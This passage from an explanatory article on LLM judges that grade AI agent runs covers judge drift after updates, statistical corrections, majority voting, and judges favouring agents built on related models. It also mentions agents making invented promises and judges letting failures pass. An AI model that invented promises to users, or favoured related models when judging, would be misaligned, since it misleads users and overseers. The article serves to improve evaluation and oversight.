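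The judge can also change. When Mohammadi updated the software that serves his model, the reply-only judge's flag rate on one type of fault dropped by 54 percentage points, while the step-checking judge repeated 392 of its 400 decisions. An evaluator should keep the labelled runs and judge them again after any change to the model, the prompt or the serving software. This takes little work, because people don't have to label anything new.

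If the old error rates are in doubt, there is a more direct method. People label a random sample of the accepted runs and another of the rejected ones, and the evaluator weights the two success rates by the size of each group. In the worked example, 66% of the 410 accepted runs and 5% of the 590 rejected runs had succeeded:

$0.41 \times 0.66 + 0.59 \times 0.05 = 0.30$

With 100 labels from each group, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Labelling 200 runs at random and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 6 points, so using this judge narrows the margin only slightly. The direct method needs new labels for every agent, because precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse old labels, but only while the judge's error rates stay the same.

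### Asking the judge more than once

Another common remedy is to ask the judge three times and take the majority verdict. If a judge errs with probability $e$ and its errors are independent, the majority errs with probability

$3e^2 - 2e^3$

An error rate of 20% would fall to about 10%. Mohammadi tested this with his step-checking judge, adding some randomness so that the three answers could differ.

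| | One verdict | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run | 10.4 seconds | 30.2 seconds |
| Faulty runs flagged (of 300) | 257 | 253 |
| Invented promises flagged (of 50) | 9 | 8 |
| Clean runs flagged (of 100) | 0 | 1 |

Taking the majority of three verdicts tripled the cost of judging without a measurable gain. The judge's errors were correlated, because the same feature of a run misled it each time. Of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed, all three verdicts missed 32, so no voting rule could have caught them. In the other 10 cases, only one verdict flagged the run.

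Independent verdicts wouldn't have helped with these promises anyway. If a judge misses a fault 82% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts would miss it 91% of the time, because majority voting makes the judge's more common verdict even more common.

A rule that flags a run when any of the three verdicts flags it would have caught 18 of the 50 invented promises, but it would have flagged 2 clean runs instead of 1. In a service where 5% of runs are faulty, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 82% to 70%. Mohammadi chose this rule after seeing the votes, so it needs a test on new runs.

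Judging the same runs repeatedly shows how much a score varies by chance. When Ma and colleagues had their judge assess each run three times, the success rates of two agents changed by less than two percentage points. But a stable score can still be wrong, and this judge rejected more than a quarter of the successes in the labelled sample.

A vote among different models may work better than repeated verdicts from one model, because different models can make different errors. Before paying for such a vote, an evaluator can use the labelled runs to count how many errors the models share.

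### Choosing a judge for the job

No single measure identifies the best judge for every purpose.

| Use of the verdicts | What matters most |
|---|---|
| Selecting runs for training | Precision at the agent's current success rate |
| Comparing agents in a benchmark | The same error rates for every agent |
| Monitoring a live service | The share of failures that the judge accepts |

An evaluator who uses a judge to select training examples has to measure the judge's precision on the agent in question, because precision falls as the agent's success rate falls. If an agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs, the judge in the worked example selects 90 successful runs and 180 failed ones.

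In reinforcement learning, rejecting successful runs also weakens the training signal, so overall accuracy matters. Wang and colleagues trained phone agents with rewards from a code check and from three LLM judges. The code check matched human judgments on 94.6% of runs, and the agent trained on its rewards succeeded on 54.6% of easy tasks. The best judge matched human judgments on 92.2% of runs, and its agent succeeded on 45.4% of easy tasks. This gap overstates the benefit of two percentage points of accuracy, because the same code check also scored the trained agents. The other two judges, compared earlier, each matched human judgments on 88.8% of runs, and both of their agents did worse.

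For a benchmark, a biased judge can still rank agents correctly. The accepted share can be written as

$a = f + (R - f)\,p$

so if $R$ and $f$ are the same for every agent and $R$ is larger, a better agent always gets a higher expected score. The trouble starts when the rates differ. Suppose two agents both succeed 30% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of their successes. If it accepts 10% of one agent's failures and 30% of the other's, their scores are 34% and 48%.

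Differences like this occur in practice. Li found that judges accept failed code patches more often from stronger agents, and judges can also favor related models. Ma and colleagues found that their Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 percentage points higher than their Gemini judge did, but other agents only 1.3 points higher. An agent built on Qwen 3.5-27B led one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.2 points with the Claude judge, 2.7 with the Gemini judge and 10.5 with the Qwen judge. The overall rankings were still very similar under all three judges. A benchmark should use a judge from a different model family than the agents if possible, and otherwise measure the judge's error rates separately for each agent.

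A judge's precision is a poor guide to how accurately it ranks agents. Wang and colleagues had each of their 30 judges rank 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, then compared the rankings with those based on human labels. The accuracy of a judge's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its F1 but 0.00 with its precision, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. A judge can achieve high precision by rejecting every doubtful run, but it may then reject far more good runs from one agent than from another. The judges' errors moved some agents by as many as 13 places.

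In a live service, nobody reviews the failures that the judge accepts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and the judge has the error rates from the worked example. It sends 40 of the failures to staff, along with 95 good runs, and closes the other 10 failures as successful. Those 10 are spread among 865 accepted runs, so staff who read 100 accepted runs at random would find about one. Testing the judge on inserted faults is an easier way to estimate what it misses, provided that the faults resemble the agent's real mistakes.
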